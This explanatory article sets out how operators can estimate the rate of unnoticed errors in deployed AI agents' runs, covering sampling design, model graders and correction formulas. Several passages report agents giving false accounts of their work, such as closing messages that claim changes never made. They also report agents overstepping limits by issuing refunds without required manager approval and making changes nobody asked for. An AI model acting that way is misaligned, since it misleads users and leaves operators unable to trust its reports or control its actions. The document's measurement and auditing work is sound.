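# Estimating how often deployed AI agents are wrong without anyone noticing

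## What counts as a hidden error and what rate is being estimated

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task: it reads a request, looks things up or changes records, and returns a result. Companies use agents to answer customers, query databases and write code, often producing more output than any staff could read. Somebody finds out when an agent crashes or reports that it could not do the task, but a wrong result that looks right may go unnoticed. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and answers for its results, can still use logs to try to estimate how often this happens. A run is one complete execution of a task, from request to final result, and its log is the stored record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output.

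In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks a support agent to add a preference for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines, to a hotel booking. The log of such a run shows the request, the booking reference that the agent had to ask for, a lookup of the reservation, and a closing message saying that the agent has added the preference. But the booking's special-requests field is still empty, which the traveller discovers at check-in.

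A patient reader who knows the tools could catch this error, because the agent confirmed a change that no call in the log made. Other errors leave no such clue. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent test queries to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program queries another). When they slightly misnamed a filter in a query to a US gene database, the API ignored the filter, returned a success code and gave a count of 37,885. The right count was 1,567. If an agent made this mistake, its log would contain a command, a success code, a well-formed response and an answer that correctly repeats the number returned. These entries are consistent with each other, so only a further query would expose the error. Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault of this general kind.

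### Why software monitoring misses these runs

Operators of ordinary software watch a few automatic measurements. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four: latency (how long responses take), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the system is). The quiet-room run and the gene query each add one to the traffic count and leave the other three measurements looking normal.

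Google's engineers count a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error. They say only end-to-end tests, which send a whole request through the system and check the output, can detect it. These tests work for requests the operator made up and knows the answer to, but the operator has no known answer to check a live request against. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that turned a stored error page into an invented news analysis while every test passed.

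A rule that checks an agent's log for several signs of success can still miss most failures. In ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test environment, an agent works on the records of a fictional company, and a program then compares those records with the required ones. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that 79,853 of 121,680 trials by 12 models failed the comparison. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent had signalled completion, had called at least one tool that changes records, and had received no explicit error in its last tool response. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper behind the figures, conclude that such signals are a poor proxy for task completion. The tasks are synthetic and hard, so the number of failures is a poor guide to how often any agent fails in live use. The two-thirds figure is more useful because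 it concerns the signals rather than the agents' skill.

### Plausible errors and their neighbours

A plausible error is a result that is wrong, looks right to its reader and triggers no software fault. The quiet-room confirmation and the gene count are both examples. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) adds two from office data work: a database query that runs cleanly but groups the figures by the wrong key, and a written explanation that says trial accounts are excluded when the agent's query includes them.

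Crashes and refusals don't count as hidden errors, because the software registers a crash and the user knows that a refused job remains undone. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) applied the distinction between admitted and unadmitted failure to 1,730 failed runs from a customer service simulation. In 616 of them, the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not happened, which Advani calls false success. In 753, the agent admitted failure or transferred the customer. The remaining 361 matched both descriptions or neither. Advani sorted the messages by word patterns and then checked 200 by hand. The two methods agreed on 91.5% of these, with a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for chance). False successes make up 6.2% of all 9,876 runs in the collection, and including the unclear cases would raise the share to 9.9%.

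False success is also narrower than plausible error because it requires a false claim that the agent completed something. An agent can do exactly what it says it did and still give a wrong count.

Policy violations are harder to classify. In another Microsoft example, a traveller wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room on a $1,450 booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket solved and told the traveller so. The message was true and the traveller got the right room, but the change broke the operator's rules. ThinkingBox scores this as a failure, like the quiet-room run, because the records differ from the required ones in both cases. Advani separates the two kinds of failure, and cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations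 in 27–78% of the runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. With shares that high, a combined rate would mostly measure rule-breaking. It seems better to count breaches separately, and to include one as a plausible error only where the policy determines the right result, as it does for the size of a refund.

### Unit, denominator and severity

Even with the definition fixed, the agent's error rate depends on what is counted. Suppose an operator has logs from 100 users with ten runs each, and every run contains three messages from the agent and twelve checkable claims. Experts find five wrong runs, each from a different user and each containing one false claim.

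| Unit | Total | Wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 12,000 | 5 | 0.04% |
| Message | 3,000 | 5 | 0.17% |
| Run | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| User | 100 | 5 | 5% |

All four rates are correct, and the largest is 120 times the smallest. Counting errors by claim misses those that involve no claim. Microsoft found that in 43.30% of failed trials the agent had made a change nobody asked for, and an agent can make such a change without mentioning it.

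A different problem with the user rate is that it grows with time. At ten runs a month and a 0.5% chance of error per run, 45% of users would meet at least one error within a year (1 − 0.995¹²⁰) if errors were independent, which they probably aren't. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of its ThinkingBox attempts. If every attempt at every task had that same chance, the model would have passed all 20 attempts on about one task in 5,000. It did so on 128 of 507 tasks. Failures cluster on particular tasks, so in live use they would presumably cluster among the people who bring those tasks. Fewer than 45% of users would then meet an error, but some would meet errors repeatedly.

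The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, passed fewer attempts than GPT-5.4 (58.31%) but passed all 20 attempts on more tasks (231).

The run is the convenient unit for work with logs, because each run has its own log and a user usually acts on one result at a time. The error rate is then the share of all runs in a stated period that contain a plausible error.

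The denominator, here all runs, needs to be defined as carefully as the count of hidden errors. Advani's 616 false successes are 35.6% of the failed runs and 6.2% of all runs. They are also 7.0% of the 8,762 runs in which the agent either succeeded or falsely claimed to have, which is roughly the figure a customer would want after the agent reports success. The most striking percentage in Advani's paper, 75.8%, comes from a second benchmark and covers only failed runs in which the agent reported a status, and only agent designs that sometimes report failure. It is sound for that group but would greatly overstate the error rate across all runs.

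Refusals belong in the denominator too. Dip and colleagues built a checking layer that withholds a count when it fails a consistency test. With faults in a quarter of runs, agents behind this layer answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, which is 2.2% of all runs. An operator who divides by answers one month and by runs the next will therefore report a lower error rate even if the agents perform the same.

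The error rate also depends on how severe a mistake must be to count. After further training, Qwen3.8-27B left the $1,450 booking alone in all 20 attempts. In 19 of them every record matched what the task required, and in the other a tag was missing. The failure rate on that task is therefore 5% or zero, depending on whether a missing tag counts as a failure. Wrong numbers also differ in severity. In the API tests, a misnamed filter inflated one chemistry database's count 691-fold, while a mistyped date on a wildlife site inflated counts by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.5. A rule that counts only results off by more than a factor of two would exclude all the wildlife errors. No threshold is right for every use, but the operator has to write one down before grading starts, because otherwise each grader will apply their own.

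### A million runs a month

In an invented example, an agent completes 1,000,000 runs in a month, and 5,000 of them contain a plausible error, a rate of 0.5%. That rate depends on the choice of unit, denominator and severity, as do the rates that AI companies publish from live traffic. A model grader, a language model instructed to judge whether a run is right or wrong, reads every log. It flags 60% of the wrong runs and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones.

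| | Wrong runs | Correct runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 19,900 | 22,900 |
| Passed | 2,000 | 975,100 | 977,100 |
| All | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The operator sees only the first two figures in the right-hand column. Everything to their left is what it would like to know.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of wrong runs that the grader flags (3,000 of 5,000, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of correct runs that it flags (19,900 of 995,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are actually wrong (3,000 of 22,900, or 13%). Most flags are false even though the grader flags only 2% of correct runs, because correct runs outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1.

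An operator that reports the share of flagged runs as its error rate gets 2.29%, more than four times the true rate. If it has people check each flag and reports only the confirmed errors, it gets 0.3%, which is below the true rate.

Precision measured in one setting also does not carry over to another. In one test, Dip and colleagues gave a model grader the results of extra consistency queries, and it flagged 82.4% of runs with a planted fault and 13.9% of clean runs. If half the runs had a planted fault, 86% of its flags would be correct. At the same rates, it would flag 142,425 of the million runs above, and 2.9% of those flags would be correct.

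No operator knows its model grader's sensitivity or false positive rate in advance. To measure these rates, an operator needs expert graders, who know the field well enough to judge a run, and a calibration set of runs that both the experts and the model have graded.

The operator also needs to choose runs for the experts by probability sampling, which gives every run a known, non-zero chance of selection. Customer complaints are not such a sample, and neither are the flagged runs alone, because the 2,000 missed errors have no chance of being selected. The chances can differ between runs. For example, the operator may split the runs into groups, called strata, and sample one in 20 flagged runs and one in 1,000 passed runs. Each wrong run found in the flagged group then counts as 20 in the estimate, and each one found in the passed group counts as 1,000.

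Any such estimate varies with which runs happen to be sampled, and a confidence interval indicates by how much. Suppose experts read 1,000 runs drawn at random, make no mistakes, and find five wrong ones. The estimate is 0.5%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 such samples, on average. Across the month's million runs, this interval is a wide range, from 1,600 to 11,600 wrong runs.

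That width comes from the first of two difficulties in estimating a rate like this, which is that any sample contains few wrong runs. A random sample of 200 logs contains one wrong run on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Reading more logs helps, and so does choosing better which ones to read.

The second difficulty is that a grader may not recognise a wrong run when reading its log. An expert who sees only the log of the gene query has no reason to object to 37,885. The confidence interval above is valid only if graders make no mistakes, and reading more logs does not fix this. Suppose graders read all 1,000,000 logs, never flag a correct run, and miss the same 40% of wrong runs that the model grader misses. They would report an error rate of 0.3% with no sampling uncertainty, but they would have missed 2,000 wrong runs.

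## Statistical theory: how many logs to read and which ones

We assume for now that experts correctly judge every log they read. All the uncertainty then comes from the unread logs, and an operator can use sampling theory to estimate and reduce it.

### Reading logs at random

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection. An operator can draw one by assigning each run a random number between 0 and 1 and sending experts the logs whose number is below 0.001. This picks about 1,000 logs from a million runs.

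If the error rate is p, a random log is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random logs are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance that a sample of 200 logs contains no wrong runs is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A clean sample still rules out high rates. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

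Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 200 clean logs the bound is 1.5%, so the month could contain up to 15,000 wrong runs. Lowering the bound to 0.5% takes about 600 clean logs.

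Kaur wants AI laboratories to publish this bound whenever a safety test finds no failures. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would still pass this test 59% of the time.

When a sample contains errors, the textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, and for a random sample it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With five errors in 1,000 logs, it is 0.22 percentage points, which gives an interval of 0.06% to 0.94%. Both ends are too low compared with the earlier interval of 0.16% to 1.16%, which is a Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from exact binomial probabilities. The textbook formula gets worse as errors get scarcer. One error in 200 logs gives a lower limit below zero,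 and no errors gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to make an error. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared several methods in simulations and found the textbook interval among the least accurate. The Clopper–Pearson interval and the similar Wilson interval did better.

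Precision depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains. If it contains k errors, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the rate, so with five errors the margin is almost 90% of the rate. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes 96 errors, and at a rate of 0.5% experts must read about 19,000 logs to find that many. Estimating it to within half its value takes about 3,100 logs. If the rate were ten times lower, they would have to read ten times as many logs for the same relative precision.

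The number of logs an operator needs to read hardly depends on its total number of runs. An operator with ten million runs a month also needs about 19,000 logs. A rule such as "read 1% of logs" would make that operator read about five times as many as it needs, and would make an operator with 100,000 runs read far too few.

### Using the model grader to choose logs

The model grader in the invented example has already read every log, and its verdicts show where errors are more common. It flagged 22,900 runs, of which 13.1% were wrong, and passed 977,100, of which 0.2% were wrong. The operator can treat the two groups as strata. To estimate the overall rate, it multiplies the error rate found in each group by the size of the group, adds the results and divides by the total number of runs. The standard error is

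√(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where W is a group's share of all runs, p its error rate and n the number of logs that experts read from it. The table applies this formula to different ways of spending 1,000 readings.

| Logs read | Wrong runs found, on average | Standard error (points) | Random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 5 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| 23 flagged, 977 passed | 5 | 0.21 | 1,080 |
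| 149 flagged, 851 passed | 21 | 0.16 | 1,850 |
| 300 flagged, 700 passed | 41 | 0.17 | 1,670 |
| 500 flagged, 500 passed | 67 | 0.20 | 1,240 |
| 900 flagged, 100 passed | 118 | 0.44 | 250 |

The best split assigns 85% of the readings to passed logs, and experts will find fewer than two wrong runs in those readings on average. This split comes from Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The rule gives each group a number of readings proportional to its size times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which measures how unpredictable a single log is. The standard deviation is about 7.5 times as large for flagged logs as for passed ones, but there are 43 times as many passed logs, so the passed group gets 5.7 times as many readings.

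If the operator's figure for the flagged group is off by five points, the overall estimate moves by only 0.11 points, because flagged runs are 2.3% of the total. An error of just 0.2 points in the passed group's figure moves the overall estimate by almost 0.2 points.

As the share of flagged logs rises above 15%, experts find more errors but the estimate gets less precise. Beyond about 600 flagged logs in 1,000, it is less precise than an estimate from a random sample. Sending experts mainly to flagged logs therefore helps them find errors to fix but is a poor way to measure how many there are. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports a similar difference between finding failures and measuring their rate, based on 5,694 prompts put to a small language model. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from five to 150 barely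 changed the share of unsafe answers, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but doubled the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe answer, from 771 to 1,554.

Even at the best split, the estimate depends on very few errors in the passed group. Each error experts find there represents about 1,150 runs, and there is a 17% chance that they find none in 851 logs. The estimate would then be about 0.3%. The rule of three gives the operator some protection in that case, because its upper limit for 851 logs without errors is about 3,400 wrong runs in the passed group.

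If the grader caught 90% of wrong runs instead of 60%, the standard error at the best split would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 points, the same as from reading 5,000 randomly chosen logs. Halving its false positive rate instead would leave the standard error at 0.16. For this purpose, a grader that flags too much is therefore better than one that misses errors.

### Why experts have to read passed logs

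Experts who read only flagged logs can never find an error rate above 0.3%, however many they read, and they cannot tell from those logs how many errors they are missing. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items for review. Applied to logs, the argument compares two cases in which the flagged logs are identical, but the passed logs are all correct in one and all wrong in the other. Experts who read only flagged logs cannot distinguish the two cases, so an upper bound that is valid in both has to allow for 977,100 missed errors.

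The two statisticians also show that experts have to read on the order of N/m passed logs to establish that fewer than m wrong runs remain among N passed ones, and that no other scheme reduces this by more than a constant factor. In the example, ruling out 1,000 missed errors requires reading about 2,900 passed logs and finding no errors. The guarantee holds only if the operator finalizes the filter before seeing the experts' verdicts. An operator who uses those verdicts to improve the model grader needs a fresh sample to measure the improved version.

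Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, shows how misleading a sample of suspicious items can be. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. A wrong translation can read well, and few people know enough Pali to notice. Metzger ranked all 46,479 translations by a risk score that combined the rarity of the passage's wording with the translation's distance from the original and from the other two models' versions. Three other language models then judged the riskiest 500 translations and a sample of 500 from each of five lower-risk bands, with a published human translation for reference.

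| Risk band | Translations | Major errors in the 500 judged | Estimated major errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top fifth | 8,796 | 4.6% | 405 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 3.4% | 316 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 1.4% | 130 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Lowest fifth | 9,295 | 1.8% | 167 |

The judges found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest translations and in 6.9% of all 3,000 they saw. Weighting each band by its size, Metzger estimated a rate of 2.9% for the whole collection, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 3.5%. The riskiest 500 contained about a tenth of the collection's major errors. The judges were models, whose verdicts Metzger checked against 500 of the author's own. The rates are therefore less certain than the interval suggests, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 28% and 2.9%.

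### Choosing the split without knowing the error rates

Neyman allocation requires the error rate in each group, which the operator is trying to estimate. One solution is a pilot, in which experts read a few logs from each group and the operator uses the results to divide up the remaining reading. This can fail badly when errors are rare. A pilot of 50 passed logs has a 90% chance of containing no errors, in which case a naive calculation treats passed logs as perfectly predictable and assigns them no further reading. In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, rules that used the results of a small pilot without adjustment could do more than ten times worse.

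Their own method chooses logs one at a time and treats a group's variability as uncertain until experts have read enough of it. On a set of real online comments, its error stayed within about 8% of the best possible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a simpler remedy: add half an error and half a correct result to each group's pilot. With this adjustment, if ten flagged logs contained one error and ten passed logs contained none, the operator would devote 96% of the remaining reading to passed logs. That is more than the ideal 85%, but the standard error would be 0.18 points, still better than with random sampling.

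Some statisticians would skip the pilot. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested sampling methods on existing human ratings of AI answers. They recommend starting by grouping answers with similar model scores and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. Disproportionate sampling gave larger gains on some datasets but backfired where the model was confident and human verdicts still varied. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that disproportionate sampling saves the most reading when the model is reliable in some groups and unreliable in others.

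Proportional sampling is safe, but it helps little when an operator has rare errors and only two groups. It would assign 23 of 1,000 readings to flagged logs and reduce the standard error only from 0.22 to 0.21 points. The operator doesn't need to find the exact best split, because anything from 100 to 300 flagged logs per 1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.17 points or less.

An operator can also form groups without a grader's verdict. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a second model answer each request ten times and groups the requests by how much the answers differ in meaning.

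### Giving each log its own chance of selection

Many model graders can give a score, such as an estimated probability that the run is wrong, as well as a verdict. The operator can then use the score to set each log's chance of selection, higher for more suspicious logs, and weight the results as it does with strata. A wrong run with a 1-in-50 chance of selection adds 50 to the total if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. Statisticians call the factor of 50 an inverse-probability weight.

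Two standard formulas use such weights. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is for samples in which no log appears twice. It adds up 1/π for every wrong run in the sample, where π is the run's chance of being in the sample, and divides the sum by the total number of runs. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is for samples drawn one log at a time, with each log returned to the pool before the next draw. It divides each result (1 for a wrong run, 0 for a correct one) by the log's chance of selection in a single draw, averages these values over all the draws, and divides the average by the total number of runs. The two estimators give similar answers when the sample is a small part of a large pool.

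Both formulas fail if some logs have no chance of selection, for the same reason that reading only flagged logs fails. A very small chance lets a single log change the estimate sharply. Suppose the grader is almost certain that a run is correct, and the run's log has a 1-in-100,000 chance of selection. If the run is wrong and experts happen to read its log, it counts as 100,000 wrong runs and raises the estimated error rate by ten percentage points. The operator should therefore set a minimum chance of selection. At 1 in 2,000, no log can add more than 0.2 points.

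Uneven weights usually make an estimate less precise. The standard measure of this loss is Leslie Kish's effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A thousand equally weighted logs have an effective sample size of 1,000. A sample of 300 flagged and 700 passed logs has one of only 732, because each passed log counts for 18 times as much as a flagged one. But the table above shows that this sample is as precise as 1,670 random logs. Kish's formula accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not the precision gained by oversampling logs that are likely to contain errors, so an operator should also track how many errors the sample contains.

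### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to measure content that breaks its rules. The statistical problem is the same as with agent errors, because violations can be rare and people can check only a small part of the total. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sampling works.

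The system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to violating content. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one view. An agent operator could similarly weight runs by the money involved if it cared more about total damage than about the number of wrong runs.

Each post's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The sampling weight is

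views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

where the small constant ε is the floor that keeps low-scoring posts eligible. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. Posts without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median. To draw the sample, the software gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U) divided by the weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. This takes a single pass through the day's posts, and those with large weights are more likely to end up in the sample.

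A language model that can read images then labels the chosen posts, following a policy description that experts have reviewed. The risk score does not affect the label. The system weights each post by the inverse of its probability of being sampled, then divides the weighted views of violating posts by the weighted views of all sampled posts. It also stores where each post's views came from, so one sample is enough for separate estimates by country or by part of the site.

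Pinterest has people check a random part of the daily sample. Before launching a measurement for a new policy, it also compares the model's results with majority votes by three human reviewers. It normally reports the model's count uncorrected, but applies an algebraic correction for labelling errors when false positives become large relative to the measured rate.

In three policy areas, violating posts were 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the area, Pinterest expects an 80% chance of detecting a 5.0% to 6.5% change in prevalence from one week to another. Prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would not have given Pinterest the same information.

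The actual prevalence figures are confidential, so the system's accuracy is hard to judge from outside. But Dobi and colleagues published a simulation with 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, and a budget of 10,000 labels. Including the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the labels. Raising the score to the fourth power brought the violating share to a fifth, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated every estimate.

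The simulation also tested what happens when the risk score becomes less accurate, as it might when a model goes out of date. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the interval widened by as much as 63%. The problem was visible in the share of violating posts in the sample, which fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but not in Kish's effective sample size, which barely changed.

Dobi and colleagues find that in many policy areas, daily fluctuations come more from how the model classifies borderline cases and from changes in what people post than from sampling error. More labels would reduce only the sampling error.

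### What changes with agent logs

Pinterest can label so many posts partly because they are short. An image takes up about 400 tokens, the units that language models process, and the policy description another 3,000. Agent logs are much longer. The 148 logs in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 287,000 tokens for research tasks and 617,000 for software repairs, and annotators took 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in each. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed errors that a model had flagged, which took an average of about 20 minutes per log for simulated customer service and 30 for coding tasks.

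At 20 minutes each, 1,000 logs take 333 hours to read, though deciding only whether a run is right or wrong may be quicker. Reading the 19,000 random logs needed to get within a fifth of the true rate would take one person 6,300 hours, or more than three years of work. Stratifying by the model grader's verdict reduces the number to about 10,300, which is still more than most operators could read every month.

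When some logs take longer to read than others, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's share of the readings by the square root of the reading time per log. If long logs take four times as long, experts read half as many of them as they otherwise would. They should still read some long logs, because an agent probably has more opportunities to go wrong in a long run.

Agent errors also tend to cluster, as they did in Microsoft's ThinkingBox trials. If an agent misnames a database filter whenever a request needs it, experts who have read one log with this error learn little from the next. The usual measure of clustering is the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for agents as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. If experts read m logs from each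 cluster, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of logs by this factor gives the effective sample size.

Suppose experts pick 100 users and read ten logs from each, because reading goes faster once they know a user's account. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 1,000 logs give only as much precision as 526 independent logs, and the standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.31 points. Kaur uses 0.1 as one illustration, but measured values can be similar. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the notes that agents keep for themselves, reports a ρ of 0.077 for 36 facts with ten runs each. The design effect was 1.69, so the 360 runs gave as much precision as 213 independent runs.

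An operator can avoid most of this loss by sampling logs individually. If 100,000 users have ten runs each, a random sample of 1,000 logs will contain only four or five pairs from the same user. The ordinary standard error is then correct for that month's error rate, however clustered the errors are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes a similar case on a website where people compare answers from AI models. The same prompt rarely appears twice there, and allowing for clustering almost never increased the variance by more than 0.1%.

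Clustering matters again when the operator wants to predict next month's rate. Many runs may start from the same template, a standard request with a few details filled in, and next month's requests may come from different templates. If the 1,000 logs come from 40 templates with 25 logs each and ρ is 0.1, they predict next month's rate about as precisely as 290 independent logs would.

The design effect is an approximation that can be poor when there are few errors. It is more reliable to redraw whole clusters from the sample at random many times and measure how much the estimate varies. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* used both methods to check whether a difference between two groups of runs could be zero, got conflicting results, and relied on the redrawing.

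Clustering also weakens the rule of three, because samples with no errors become more common. In the extreme case where all ten of a user's runs are right or wrong together, 200 logs from 20 users contain only 20 independent results. At an error rate of 0.5%, such a sample has a 90% chance of containing no errors, compared with 37% for 200 unrelated logs. When no errors are found, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 14%, not 1.5%.

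## Statistical theory: correcting the count of an imperfect grader

So far the model grader has only helped to choose which logs experts read. But it has also read all 1,000,000 logs and flagged 22,900 of them, and an operator would like to turn that count into an error rate. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a whole population with a cheap, imperfect test, and the oldest correction comes from epidemiology. The methods below still assume that experts correctly judge every log they read.

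### From flagged share to error rate

Flags come from wrong runs and from correct ones. If θ is the error rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, then

flagged share = sθ + f(1 − θ)

In the running example, wrong runs contribute 60% of 0.5%, or 0.30%, and correct runs contribute 2% of 99.5%, or 1.99%. The total is 2.29%, as before. Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

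This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Here it divides 0.29% by 58% and gives the right answer, 0.5%.

False flags raise the uncorrected flagged share and missed errors lower it. The two effects cancel when the true error rate equals f / (1 − s + f), which is 4.8% for this grader. The flagged share is too high when the error rate is below that point and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Its flagged share overstates error rates below 25% and understates those above.

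When errors are rare, false positives distort the raw count far more than misses do. Dobi and colleagues write the relative error of the raw count as f/θ − (1 − s + f), where θ is the true error rate, s is the grader's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate. The first term grows without limit as errors get rarer, whereas misses can lower the count by at most 100%. If 0.1% of items are violations, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate gives a count 90% too high. In the running example, the relative error is 4 − 0.42, so the raw count is 358% too high.

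A grader that misses errors but has no false positives reports too low an error rate. If it catches 20% of wrong runs, it reports 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and the correction multiplies its count by five. Multiplying doesn't help if the grader flags nothing, as happened with an ordering agent in *Catching One in Five* (2026). A grader with 20% sensitivity would flag about 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong runs. So if a month passes without flags, either there were almost no errors or the grader misses the kind that occurred, and the operator can't tell which from the count alone.

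### The false positive rate is expensive to measure

The formula returned exactly 0.5% because the example supplies s and f. A real operator has to estimate them from a calibration set, and the estimates are uncertain. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainties as follows, where p is the flagged share among n graded runs, and the calibration set contains m₀ correct and m₁ wrong runs:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

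With a million graded runs, the first term hardly matters. The third is also small because θ² is 0.000025. Even if the operator has only 50 wrong runs from which to measure sensitivity, that adds a standard error of 0.06 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the middle term, which reflects error in the estimated false positive rate.

If experts supply 500 correct logs, the standard error of f is 0.63 percentage points. Dividing by s − f raises this to about 1.1 points in the corrected error rate, which is twice the rate itself. On average, the grader flags ten of the 500 logs. If it flags eight, the operator estimates f at 1.6% and the corrected rate at 1.2%. If it flags twelve, those estimates become 2.4% and −0.2%. The chance of twelve or more flags is about 30%.

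Reducing this contribution to 0.1 points takes about 58,000 correct logs. At 20 minutes each, that is some 19,000 hours of reading.

Users of the formula often replace negative results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so when estimating how many of 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. The model that compared them had wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so any flagged share below 3.2% became an estimate of zero. But three in 94 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.7% and 9%. Such a zero mostly reflects a calibration set that was too small, so it has to be reported with an interval. The study calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the calibration results.

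Correcting the count with a very small calibration set can make it less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that found this for medical tests. In the running example, the raw count is off by 1.79 points, and the corrected count's typical error is larger than that if the operator measured f on fewer than about 180 correct logs.

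*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a case in which an automatic scorer found an 11.3-point difference between two experimental conditions. Correcting for the scorer's measured error rates reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The corrected figure was closer to the 7.0 points found by the study's main rater, also a language model, but the interval was too wide to show which condition scored higher.

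At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about one-tenth of the measured rate. The grader in the running example is far above that threshold, because its false positive rate of 2% is almost nine-tenths of its measured rate of 2.29%.

Experts can correct for false positives with less work by reading a random sample of the flagged logs. With 1,000 logs, they can estimate the share of all runs that were flagged and contain a real error (0.30%) with a standard error of only 0.02 percentage points. This estimate still leaves out the errors that the grader passed.

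### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the expert labels only to measure the grader. But if the labels come from a random sample of the month's runs, they also measure the error rate directly, and it is wasteful to ignore that. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources:

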